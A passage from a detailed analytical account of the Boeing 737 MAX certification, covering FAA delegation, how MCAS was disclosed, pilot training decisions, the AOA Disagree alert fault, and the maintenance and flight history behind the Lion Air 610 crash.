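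Some evidence also supports Boeing's reply that it repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS" and that Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff. The Special Committee reported that both Boeing and the FAA had identified MCAS in their certification flight tests and had flown both with it working and with it switched off.

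The email and Boeing's reply can both be accurate. An FAA employee could have heard the name, and even watched a test, without learning how many sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers would not have learned either fact from the certification documents.

The description was also partly true, since MCAS ran in the same system as speed trim, which is probably why the plan seemed acceptable to the people who made it. But it also linked MCAS to speed trim's long, safe record. In January 2020, after both crashes, the Special Committee still introduced MCAS as an extension of speed trim and noted that the flight control system behind it had 200 million flight hours of safe operation. Those hours were not evidence of how MCAS would behave, because MCAS used the stabilizer for a different purpose, to make the control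 column feel heavier.

The rules MCAS had to meet also depended on how the FAA classified it. If it was part of a system for identifying or preventing a stall, it would not have met FAA guidance, because it was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not rule out that MCAS was part of such a system and asked the FAA to check. The FAA later found in stall tests that the aircraft met the rules without MCAS, which suggests that Boeing's classification was defensible. The panel's question was still reasonable, but it would have been more useful before certification.

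### What reached the FAA about MCAS

Many of the MAX certification documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. An engineer could read one carefully without learning how the whole function worked. The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

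According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing submitted the hazard ratings at about the point when the FAA authorises its own official flight tests, much too late for the agency to influence the design. The FAA received only a summary, while the detailed assumptions stayed in internal Boeing documents, including those in which the ten-second simulator result kept appearing. Gates also reports that the assessment Boeing sent to the FAA left out its assumptions about how pilots would react.

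In June 2020, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, the department's independent auditor, compiled a timeline of the certification. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the 2016 changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not.

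Boeing could truthfully say that people at the FAA knew about the low-speed version of MCAS, but this is a weak defence because those people were testing how the aircraft flew with MCAS working or switched off. The engineers responsible for assessing what would happen if MCAS acted on false data did not know about the low-speed version. The FAA shares the blame for this, since it had no reliable way to pass the information between its offices.

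#### Two calculations in the certification file

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned some of the technical work. One of its objections concerned the arithmetic for the hazardous case, a runaway stabilizer in a wind-up turn. The limit for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing assumed that the aircraft had only a 10⁻³ chance of being in the relevant part of its flight envelope, and multiplied this by the chance of the system failing:

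10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

With this assumption, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours could meet a target of once in 10 million. The panel said this was not a standard way to show compliance. It understood the guidance to provide the 10⁻³ figure only to help choose which flight tests to run. The discount is also reasonable only if the failure is much less serious in normal flight. Boeing believed this was true of MCAS because it had rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", but the accidents showed otherwise.

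Its other objection was that a required demonstration had not put the aircraft far enough out of trim. The regulation calls for three seconds of unwanted stabilizer movement. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, three seconds would give 0.81 degrees, and a full activation at low speed would give 2.5. The demonstration therefore covered about a quarter of the stabilizer movement MCAS could command in one activation. Boeing had complied with the regulation as written, which assumes that a pilot will step in after three seconds.

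#### The missing issue paper

None of the programme's 88 issue papers was devoted to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had known the details, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a way that regulators had not considered when they wrote the rules. It also thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators, and that FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design.

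These judgements were made with hindsight. Boeing's engineers had raised questions about the single sensor and the risk of the aircraft ending up badly out of trim, but decided that neither called for a redesign. An FAA engineer might have accepted the same reassurances. The panel's view is still plausible, because an issue paper would have required someone to describe the whole function in one place, and someone with no delivery schedule to meet would have had to agree with the answer.

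### Pressure on authorized representatives

In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorized representatives, 39 percent of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures don't show how common pressure was among all the representatives, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond and people who feared for their jobs less likely. The figures also don't show that anyone approved a design they believed to be unsafe.

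The protections that Boeing and the FAA had put in place may not have been enough. FAA rules require a company to shield its representatives from commercial pressure, and the Special Committee describes anonymous reporting tools and other ways to raise concerns. These are of little use to a representative who expects to suffer for using them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review records that the FAA's Boeing office had also interviewed representatives and issued a formal finding about undue pressure, which required Boeing to correct the problem.

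FAA employees had similar worries about their own agency. In a draft survey of its aviation safety staff from February 2020, 43 percent of respondents believed the FAA delegated too many certification activities, and 49 percent did not expect safety concerns to be addressed. Thirty-four percent named fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report safety issues. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

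That finding complicates the committee's argument, because giving government engineers more of the work would not have been enough to make the oversight independent if managers were willing to overrule them in Boeing's favour.

### The dispute over delegation

The committee's majority staff said that the delegation was excessive and had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The senior Republicans on the full committee and its aviation subcommittee said in *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020) that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be reexamined.

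The argument over delegation dates back to at least 1973, when the congressman Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The NTSB's chairman replied that the problems the NTSB had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from delegation itself. Congress left the system alone, and in 2012 and 2018 it told the FAA to delegate more.

The Special Committee made the fullest case for delegation. It supported the usual argument about limited staff with figures. The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 people and relied on some 7,500 private designees across the industry. The committee added that government engineers' knowledge of new technology can go out of date. It also said that designees must meet standards of training and experience, and are legally independent of their employers when they act for the FAA. It therefore rejected the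 term "self-certification" for delegation and warned against dismantling the system.

The argument about staff and expertise is hard to dispute. But delegation was supposed to let the FAA concentrate on new and critical designs, and on the MAX the agency delegated the safety assessments of MCAS, which was both new and critical. And although the representatives are legally independent, Boeing still pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

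The committee also pointed to aviation's safety record, reporting that deaths on air carriers had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. The improvement is real, but the US figure for 2019 excludes the two MAX accidents, both in that fiscal year, because they happened on foreign airlines, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. With about a billion US passengers a year, the 346 deaths would have added about 35 per 100 million.

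The Special Committee's account of the MAX also deserves less weight than its general case for delegation. Its meetings with the FAA and Boeing were collaborative, and it was instructed to review the process without evaluating the aircraft or the assumptions behind it. The committee could therefore find that the FAA had appropriately chosen its level of involvement without the committee having tested whether the agency understood what it delegated.

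The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is adequately engaged. But it found that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel wanted the FAA to review whether its Boeing office had enough experienced engineers, so that a shortage would not determine which work the FAA kept and which it delegated to Boeing.

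The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) made no recommendations in its timeline, but it followed up with an audit in February 2021. The OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that weaknesses in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the Lion Air crash. The OIG also concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not give its representatives enough independence.

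In October 2015, while the MAX was still in development, the same office had warned that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODA companies and did not fully target its oversight according to risk. More than five years later, the auditors found that the FAA had still not put a risk-based approach into practice.

The evidence about MCAS supports the Joint Authorities Technical Review's position better than either of the stronger ones. If the FAA had kept the review of both safety assessments, it could still have approved them, because they described an older version of MCAS and left out the evidence about slow pilot reactions. But the delegation was not harmless, because the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what was new and then used that information to decide how much of Boeing's work to check. A larger FAA staff would have helped only if some of them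 had looked for what Boeing had not pointed out.

The FAA could keep more of the work when it chose to. HSToday reports that when the agency recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself. It was examining a small number of changes to a grounded aircraft that the whole industry was watching, so this does not show that it could do the same for every new airliner. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations, but two remain open on the auditors' list, one to update the Changed Product Rule and the other to set clearer procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training.

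## What pilots were told and how airlines trained them

The FAA estimated that a pilot who already flew the previous 737 needed about two hours of computer-based training to move to the MAX. Neither that training nor the flight crew manual explained MCAS. Boeing had wanted to avoid simulator training from the start of the programme. Two years before the FAA decided whether to require it, Boeing advertised that pilots would not need it.

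### Why Level B was worth so much

When pilots move between two versions of an aircraft, the FAA requires them to train only in the differences. It sets the minimum at one of five levels:

| Level | Kind of difference | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots should know about it, but it hardly affects how they operate the aircraft | Reading a bulletin or marked pages, with no test |
| B | Minor changes in procedure | A lecture, video or computer course, with a simple test |
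| C | A system or task that takes practice | A device for practising that system or task |
| D | Changes that affect how pilots fly the aircraft | Generally a full flight simulator |
| E | Changes that demand the most new skill | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

A pilot could complete Level B training anywhere with a tablet. For Level D, the pilot had to travel to one of the airline's simulators, which cost millions of dollars each, and could not fly passengers in the meantime. Only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide in January 2020, according to figures collected by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Southwest Airlines had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for 4,200.

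House staff thought that training all these pilots could take years, but a rough calculation gives a shorter time. If each simulator trained two pilots at a time in six three-hour sessions a day, American would need 350 days and Southwest about 280. During that time, the airlines would not be able to use the simulators for anything else, and many of their pilots would be unable to fly the new aircraft until they were trained.

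Boeing took on some of this risk. In December 2011 it promised Southwest, its first US customer for the MAX, $1 million for each MAX it delivered if for any reason Southwest's pilots could not fly the new and previous versions interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond ten hours.

House staff estimated that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million if the FAA had required simulator training. That estimate is probably too high because it appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without them, the total is about $280 million. The $1 million payment also depended on whether pilots could switch between the two versions, which they might have been able to do after a single simulator session. The promise to cover training costs applied more directly to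 a simulator requirement. Leverkuhn and Teal, who ran the MAX programme, said they had been largely unaware of the contract.

In March 2014 Boeing also promised Ethiopian Airlines training "limited to Level B Training only", in slides with a small note that certification was still pending. A press release that July left out the caveat and stated that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA had not agreed to this by the following April, when an official at Rockwell Collins, a Boeing supplier, asked whether it had.

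The Level B training target also affected the plane's design. In 2014 a senior employee worried that some new cockpit alerts would endanger the target. House staff concluded that it was also a reason not to add a synthetic airspeed indicator, which would have given pilots a separate estimate of their speed.

In a July 2014 email exchange, Forkner, then a technical pilot on the programme who was working on pilot checklists, suggested presenting one trim technique as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill", since this carried the least risk to Level B. A colleague feared that the skill was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or for those who relied too much on automation. Forkner replied: "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into". The checklists do not seem to have concerned MCAS, but Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS assumed that pilots would use a similar skill to promptly trim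 away any unwanted force on the control column.

### What the FAA's training group knew

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which would set the training, doubted that Level B was enough. On 10 May 2015 the group sent FAA headquarters a memo listing six new systems that might need more, some of which it expected to require a full flight simulator. It also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet newer certification rules because of their effect on pilot training. In November, Forkner wrote that failing to get Level B for one of the six, a system that warned pilots about excessive roll, would be "a planet-killer for the MAX". The FAA eventually decided that Boeing had resolved its concerns about all six.

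MCAS was not on the list. In June 2015 Boeing briefed the group on MCAS and described it as software that could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn. Boeing accepted this account in a May 2025 agreement with the US Department of Justice, under which it avoided prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. The description was accurate at the time of the briefing.

### 30 March 2016

At about 8:00 that morning, Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds. At 11:16 Forkner, by then chief technical pilot, emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group and asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and the training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it worked only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the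 redesign, agreed.

The timing does not show that Forkner was hiding the redesign, although it looks damning. House staff could not interview him or establish whether he had heard about it. Leverkuhn and Teal both said that someone should have told him and his team, but neither was certain that anyone had. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request to the FAA, and Teal answered four questions about it with "I don't recall".

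The best evidence that Forkner, the chief technical pilot, did not know is a private exchange from eight months later. On 15 November 2016, he was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He sent a colleague a message headed "shocker alerT!" and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. They would have had little reason to write this to each other if they had known since March.

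The FAA had provisionally approved Level B on 16 August. Forkner had told colleagues that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane", but Boeing had made such a change four and a half months before the approval.

The two pilots' conduct after the simulator session is harder to excuse. The facts Boeing agreed with the Department of Justice do not name them, but the senior one held Forkner's job. According to this account, he spoke to an FAA training official about the simulator flight soon afterwards and did not mention what he had learned. On 17 November the group sent Boeing a draft of its training report. Boeing replied five days later, asking it to delete a reference to MCAS and saying they had already agreed to leave out something "outside normal operating envelope". The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017. The report, published on 5 July,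 set training at Level B and did not mention MCAS. Neither did the manuals and training material for US airlines.

Boeing accepted these facts as part of a deal, so they bind the company but not Forkner, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022. In *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, Ryan, Babu and colleagues (2024) argued on behalf of victims' families that the official account should be broadened to begin in May 2013 and cover more employees. They have a point about the motive, since Boeing employees were already discussing in 2013 how to limit the effect of MCAS on training. But the low-speed version that Boeing later concealed from the training group did not exist until 2016.

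The FAA was also partly to blame. Some of its certification staff had heard about the low-speed version of MCAS, but the training group had separate managers and relied on Boeing's technical pilots to tell it what had changed. The group's evaluation flights probably would not have revealed the problem, because MCAS would rarely have activated with a working sensor.

The group could not consider whether pilots needed training for the new version of MCAS because it did not know that version existed. Even if it had known, it might not have required simulator training. It had dropped its objections to six other systems, and it did not know that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to a runaway stabilizer.

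### How Boeing answered airlines that wanted simulators

The FAA's decision set the minimum training for US airlines. Regulators abroad could require more, and any airline could choose to give its pilots more. Boeing tried to prevent this extra training. In March 2017, when a sales director for Africa and the Caribbean passed on an airline's question about training costs, Forkner replied that no simulator training would be required to move to the MAX, that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and that the company would confront any regulator who tried to require it.

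On 5 June 2017 Forkner complained in an instant message that Lion Air might want simulator training for the MAX, "maybe because of their own stupidity". He called them "idiots". He named Lion Air itself in the message, not its Malaysian sister company Malindo Air, which had begun flying the MAX in May. A Lion Air MAX crashed in the Java Sea less than 17 months later.

Forkner also emailed an airline that day and the next to talk it out of simulator training. The published emails do not identify the airline, though the dates suggest it may have been Lion Air. He told the airline that a simulator requirement would be "quite burdensome", and that the only difference in procedure between the two versions once the engines were running was that the landing gear handle no longer had an "off" position. He wrote that Boeing did not understand what the airline would gain from a three-hour session.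 The airline gave up the idea.

In December Forkner boasted that he had made another foreign airline "feel stupid" for wanting more training and had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Boeing apologised for the messages in January 2020 and said they did not reflect its values. But in September 2016 it had given Forkner's team an award for helping to develop the Level B training. Forkner did not report to Leverkuhn or Teal, and both said they had not known he was pressuring airlines.

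An airline could still have insisted on simulator training, against the manufacturer's advice and at its own expense. It might have had to wait, since the supplier TRU did not announce the delivery of the first MAX full flight simulator until November 2017. The training would have prepared crews for MCAS only if it had included a false activation, and an airline that had never heard of MCAS could not have asked for one.

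In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation with two slides on MCAS. The slides described a system that lowered the nose automatically near a stall, did not operate in normal flight, and moved the trim wheel by a small amount. Southwest did not pass this on to its MAX pilots. If it had, the pilots would have learned that MCAS existed, but after March 2016 the description would have been wrong about how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. Leaving the old wording in the manual would probably have been inadequate for the same reason.

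### The AOA Disagree alert

The manual described an alert that would have helped pilots recognise a bad sensor, but the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The AOA Disagree message was supposed to appear when readings from the two angle of attack (AOA) vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on the previous 737 since 2006 and was part of the MAX's approved design.

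The cause was a confusion between this alert and the AOA indicator, an optional dial that shows the angle of attack. Rockwell Collins wrote the display software to Boeing's requirements, which changed several times:

- **January 2014.** A joint review concluded that the alert should work only on aircraft with the optional indicator.
- **November 2014.** After Collins asked for clarification, Boeing decided that the alert should work without the indicator. Collins delivered software that did this in early 2015.
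- **May 2015.** Boeing reported another fault. The alert could appear even when one side had no valid data to compare.
- **July 2015.** Collins fixed this by making the software check that the indicator was on display, so the alert again depended on the indicator. Boeing tested the change and accepted it without noticing the side effect.

Fewer than a fifth of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the indicator. Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. Its internal review concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. An authorized representative agreed that the fix could wait for a software update planned for 2020.

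Boeing initially did not tell the FAA or the airlines that the angle-of-attack disagree alert worked only on aircraft with the optional angle-of-attack indicator. On 5 October 2017 an employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less formal notice to airlines, reasoning that the alert was not a safety issue and pilots had no procedure for its absence. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it. It kept delivering aircraft with the fault, and in August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert. About 200 aircraft had the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash, and Boeing told the FAA only after the crash. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the indicator, so the alert did not work on either aircraft that crashed.

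In 2019 Boeing publicly blamed its supplier's software, which was misleading because Boeing had tested and accepted the change. John Hamilton, its chief engineer for commercial aircraft, told Congress that he was "not sure why we didn't notify the customers".

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety because it gave extra information and did not call for any particular action. The Indonesian investigators, in a report quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the lack of the alert made the crew significantly less aware of what was happening.

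Boeing was right that the message would not have told pilots to use the cutout switches. A crew that did not know about MCAS would have had no reason to connect a bad vane with a moving stabilizer. But the message would have pointed to one cause for several confusing alarms, and pilots could have reported it to mechanics after landing. The vane on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees, twice the difference needed to trigger the message.

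### How much pilots needed to know

Boeing considered and rejected a separate cockpit light for MCAS failures. Notes from a May 2014 meeting include the question of whether pilots needed any warning that the software had failed to act: "after all, what would the crew do?" The question was fair, because in normal flight the crew would probably do nothing.

Boeing reasoned similarly about the manual. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, "rather than try to educate them on the system details". An airliner has far more systems than a pilot can know in depth, and irrelevant detail can obscure what matters. The runaway stabilizer checklist was meant to work regardless of what was moving the stabilizer, so on this view a pilot only needed to notice the movement and follow the steps.

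Leverkuhn and Teal added that keeping the two versions alike was a safety measure, because a pilot might fly the older aircraft from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which one it was. This is a good reason to make the two aircraft behave the same way, but it does not justify leaving out a difference between them, such as the control column's inability to interrupt MCAS.

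Pilots objected strongly to the omission. Dan Carey, who led the pilots' union at American Airlines, called it a "huge error of omission", and the union at Southwest sued Boeing. The unions' members had an interest in the dispute, but the Indonesian investigators gave a more specific reason for concern. A crew that did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the speed trim system, which also turned the trim wheel without a command, though more slowly. Because some automatic movement was normal on a 737, pilots had to recognise that this movement was abnormal before they could use the checklist.

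The flight before the Lion Air crash provides some evidence for Boeing's position. The crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches without knowing that it existed, so the procedure could work even when pilots hadn't been told about the system. But an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had told them to cut the power, and an airline can't count on a third pilot being there.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that pilots needed practice as well as information. She testified to Congress for the main professional society in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (Endsley, 2019), she said training should give pilots an accurate mental model of new automation, including its limits and how to recover when it fails. She said pilots should have experienced MCAS failures in a simulator because the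 system directly affected control of the aircraft. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, also argued that pilots should first face such emergencies in a simulator rather than with passengers on board.

Boeing's argument works for details that would not change what a pilot does, but the essential facts about MCAS would. Boeing could have explained in a short paragraph that MCAS could lower the nose because of one bad sensor, that it could start again after the pilot had corrected it, and that the cutout switches would stop it but pulling back on the column would not. These facts would have helped a crew choose the right checklist and leave the switches off. Endsley's point about practice still holds, because a pilot who has read such a paragraph may not remember it while several alarms are going off.

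In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material remained valid. By October, after the second crash, Hamilton acknowledged that pilots wanted more information and said Boeing would add it to the manuals. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service.

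## Lion Air Flight 610: the repair, the previous flight and the accident

The sensor that triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. An engineer had fitted it in Denpasar, on Bali, the evening before. On the aircraft's one flight between the repair and the accident, the crew had the same alarms and nose-down movements, used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. Very little of what they learned reached the crew of flight 610 the next morning.

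### The repair in Florida

The sensor came from an older 737 flown by Lion Air's sister company Malindo Air. Malindo removed it in August 2017 because speed and altitude readings kept disappearing from the first officer's display. According to the final report of KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), the sensor went to Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Miramar, Florida. Xtra found that the vane had eroded, replaced it, recalibrated the sensor and approved it for service on 3 November 2017. The sensor then sat in storage at Batam, Indonesia, for ten months.

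Inside each sensor, two devices called resolvers convert the angle of the vane into electrical signals. To calibrate them, a technician locks the vane at zero and turns each resolver until a test instrument reads 45 degrees. Xtra used a different instrument from the one named in the manufacturer's manual, as the manual allowed, and this instrument had an extra switch position, "relative", which subtracts a fixed amount from every reading. If a technician left the switch there by mistake, the instrument would read 45 degrees when the resolver was at a different angle. Both resolvers would be wrong by the same amount, and the final checks, made with the same switch setting, would not reveal the error.

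Investigators tried this at Xtra in December 2018 and produced a sensor that passed testing with a 25-degree error. The size of the error depends on the resolver's position when someone moves the switch, so it could as easily have been 21 degrees.

The case against Xtra is indirect, because searchers never identified any part of the sensor in the wreckage. KNKT concluded that Xtra had "most likely" miscalibrated the sensor, since the error appeared as soon as the aircraft gathered speed on its first takeoff with it and stayed constant afterwards. Xtra had no written instructions for using the substitute instrument, and the FAA's local office did not notice this when it accepted Xtra's report that the instrument was equivalent. The Los Angeles Times reported that the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day KNKT published its findings.

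### The installation test in Denpasar

Lion Air needed a new sensor because the original left sensor had a broken wire that lost contact in the cold. From 26 October 2018, warning flags replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings on several flights. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar reset circuit breakers, ran self-tests that passed, and released the aircraft, but the fault came back. On 28 October the engineer in Denpasar decided to replace the sensor and ordered a spare from Batam.

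Replacing the sensor was the right repair for the fault the crews had reported, but it made the aircraft more dangerous. The aircraft's computers had detected that the old sensor's signal was invalid and removed the affected readings from the display. The replacement sent a steady, plausible but incorrect signal, which the computers accepted as valid.

The maintenance manual required a test after installation. Denpasar did not have the recommended test fixture, so the engineer had to use an alternative method, which was to move the vane to its top, middle and bottom positions and read the angle from an onboard computer each time. Boeing and the NTSB later tried this method on a sensor they had deliberately set 33 degrees out:

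| Vane position | Required reading | Reading from the bad sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0°, within 5° | −31.9° |
| Top | 100°, within 5° | 67.6° |
| Bottom | −100°, within 5° | An "invalid" message |

KNKT concluded from this and later tests that the alternative method could also detect an error of 20 or 21 degrees.

The engineer said the Denpasar test had been satisfactory but had not recorded the angles, although the maintenance company's procedures required it. The engineer also gave investigators photographs. One supposedly showed the captain's display after the repair, but the display's clock showed a time before the spare had arrived. Others showed the onboard computer during a test, but on a different aircraft. KNKT said only that it could not determine whether the test had been done properly. If the sensor was already 21 degrees out, as KNKT believed, a proper test should have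 detected the error, so the engineer probably either skipped the test or did it badly.

### The flight of 28 October

Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta late that evening with 182 passengers. The engineer had told the captain about the new sensor, and the captain mentioned it in his briefing. A third pilot, a MAX-qualified first officer from the Lion Air group, was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat.

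The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground, and a message warned that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The captain held the nose at 15 degrees and kept takeoff power. He gave control to the first officer, compared both displays with the standby instrument and worked out that his own was wrong.

MCAS activated once the flaps were up. The captain had looked down to get the checklist handbook when the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose and trim, and the first officer answered that the column was heavy. The captain noticed that whenever the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds later. After this happened three times, he treated it as a runaway stabilizer and moved the switches to cutout.

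In KNKT's account, the third pilot watched the flight path while one pilot flew and the other looked for a checklist. That was important, but more limited than telling the crew to cut power to the stabilizer trim, for which he often gets the credit. The crew had been through 12 MCAS activations in about 3 minutes 40 seconds before they cut the power.

A few minutes later the captain switched the trim motor back on, and the nose-down movement resumed almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The third pilot asked whether they should return to Denpasar. The captain continued because the aircraft was under control, the weather was good and none of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. The stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. Boeing had records of 27 stick shaker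 activations on 737s from 2001 to 2018. In those cases, 18 crews turned back, three diverted and five continued, including this one.

### What the captain wrote in the log

The captain reported "IAS and ALT Disagree shown after take-off" in the aircraft's maintenance log, meaning that his airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. He also reported that the "FEEL DIFF PRESS" light had come on. This light concerns the system that sets how heavy the control column feels.

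The captain did not report the stick shaker, the uncommanded movement of the stabilizer, the use of the runaway stabilizer checklist or the hour or more of trimming by hand. He had also put the cutout switches back to normal after landing, so the engineer who came aboard could not see that the crew had used them. He told KNKT he had thought the stick shaker was a result of the problems he did report. That was a reasonable guess, but the airline's manual still required him to report the stick shaker.

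The engineer in Jakarta followed the procedure for an altitude disagreement, flushed the pressure lines on the left side, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. The engineer skipped a required leak test, but that test would not have found the fault. Neither the airspeed nor the altitude procedure included a check of the angle of attack (AOA) readings. The procedure for an AOA Disagree alert did, but that alert did not work on this aircraft.

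The captain gave the airline more detail than he gave the engineer. In a separate electronic safety report, he wrote that the speed trim system was "also running to the wrong direction" and that he suspected the difference in airspeed was the cause. He had mistaken MCAS for the older system. He also messaged the manager on duty, who was in Saudi Arabia and thought the fault was routine. The safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

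KNKT considered the flight a serious incident, which Indonesian law required it to investigate. A full log entry might not have led the engineer to the sensor, although the stick shaker, which responds to the angle of attack, would have been a good clue. The entry would have helped the next crew more directly, because they would have learned from it that the stabilizer had run nose-down and that the cutout switches had stopped it.

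### The accident flight

The captain and first officer of flight 610 each had more than 5,000 flying hours, mostly on 737s. The captain had flu, and the airline had called in the first officer at four that morning. The cockpit voice recorder recorded them discussing a faulty radio direction finder, but not the problems logged the night before.

They took off shortly after 6:20. The left stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted, and within 40 seconds the first officer had reported that the airspeeds and then the altitudes disagreed. He asked whether the captain wanted to go back and got no answer. He also asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude. The answer could not show which altimeter was right, because the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft itself. At 6:21:37 the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did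 not perform them.

At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The aircraft lost some 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose back up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, but less than three minutes later the flaps retracted again, with no discussion on the recording, and MCAS restarted.

#### Twenty-one activations

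From 6:25:27 until the captain handed over control a little over five minutes later, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. The durations in KNKT's account add up to about a minute and a half of MCAS trim and about two minutes of opposing trim by the captain. He needed longer because the pilots' switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. He mostly kept the trim above 5 units on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. The altitude varied around 5,000 feet.

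The first officer was working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He had taken 3 minutes 40 seconds to find it after the captain first asked for its memorised steps, although it was the second item in the index on the handbook's cover. The checklist could hardly have helped them, because the pilots were meant to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was in trim and stable, which it never was. They were also meant to distrust a reading more than 20 knots from the value in a table, but the captain's and first officer's readings were only about 15 knots apart.

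The first officer was also answering the radio, although in an emergency the airline's manual assigned that task to the pilot flying. He had reported a "flight control problem", but neither pilot declared an emergency, and the controller's procedures did not treat such a report as an emergency. The controller gave them eight heading changes. At 6:28 the captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger and asked someone to look at what was happening. The engineer was not qualified on the MAX.

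#### The last minute

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. Soon afterwards the trim was at 5.4 units. The captain did not mention that he had been countering the aircraft's automatic trim every few seconds, and the first officer had been reading a checklist for most of that time.

| MCAS starts | MCAS runs for | First officer trims back for | Trim setting | Pull on the column |
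|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

Over these four activations, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it back up for ten. He tried to hold the nose up by pulling on the control column instead, eventually with a force of 103 pounds. The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time.

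The captain was asking over the radio for other traffic to stay clear of his altitude. At 6:31:33 the first officer told him that the aircraft was flying down. The first officer repeated this, and the captain replied that it was OK. Ten seconds later the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated for the last time at 6:31:53, and the recordings stopped within two seconds.

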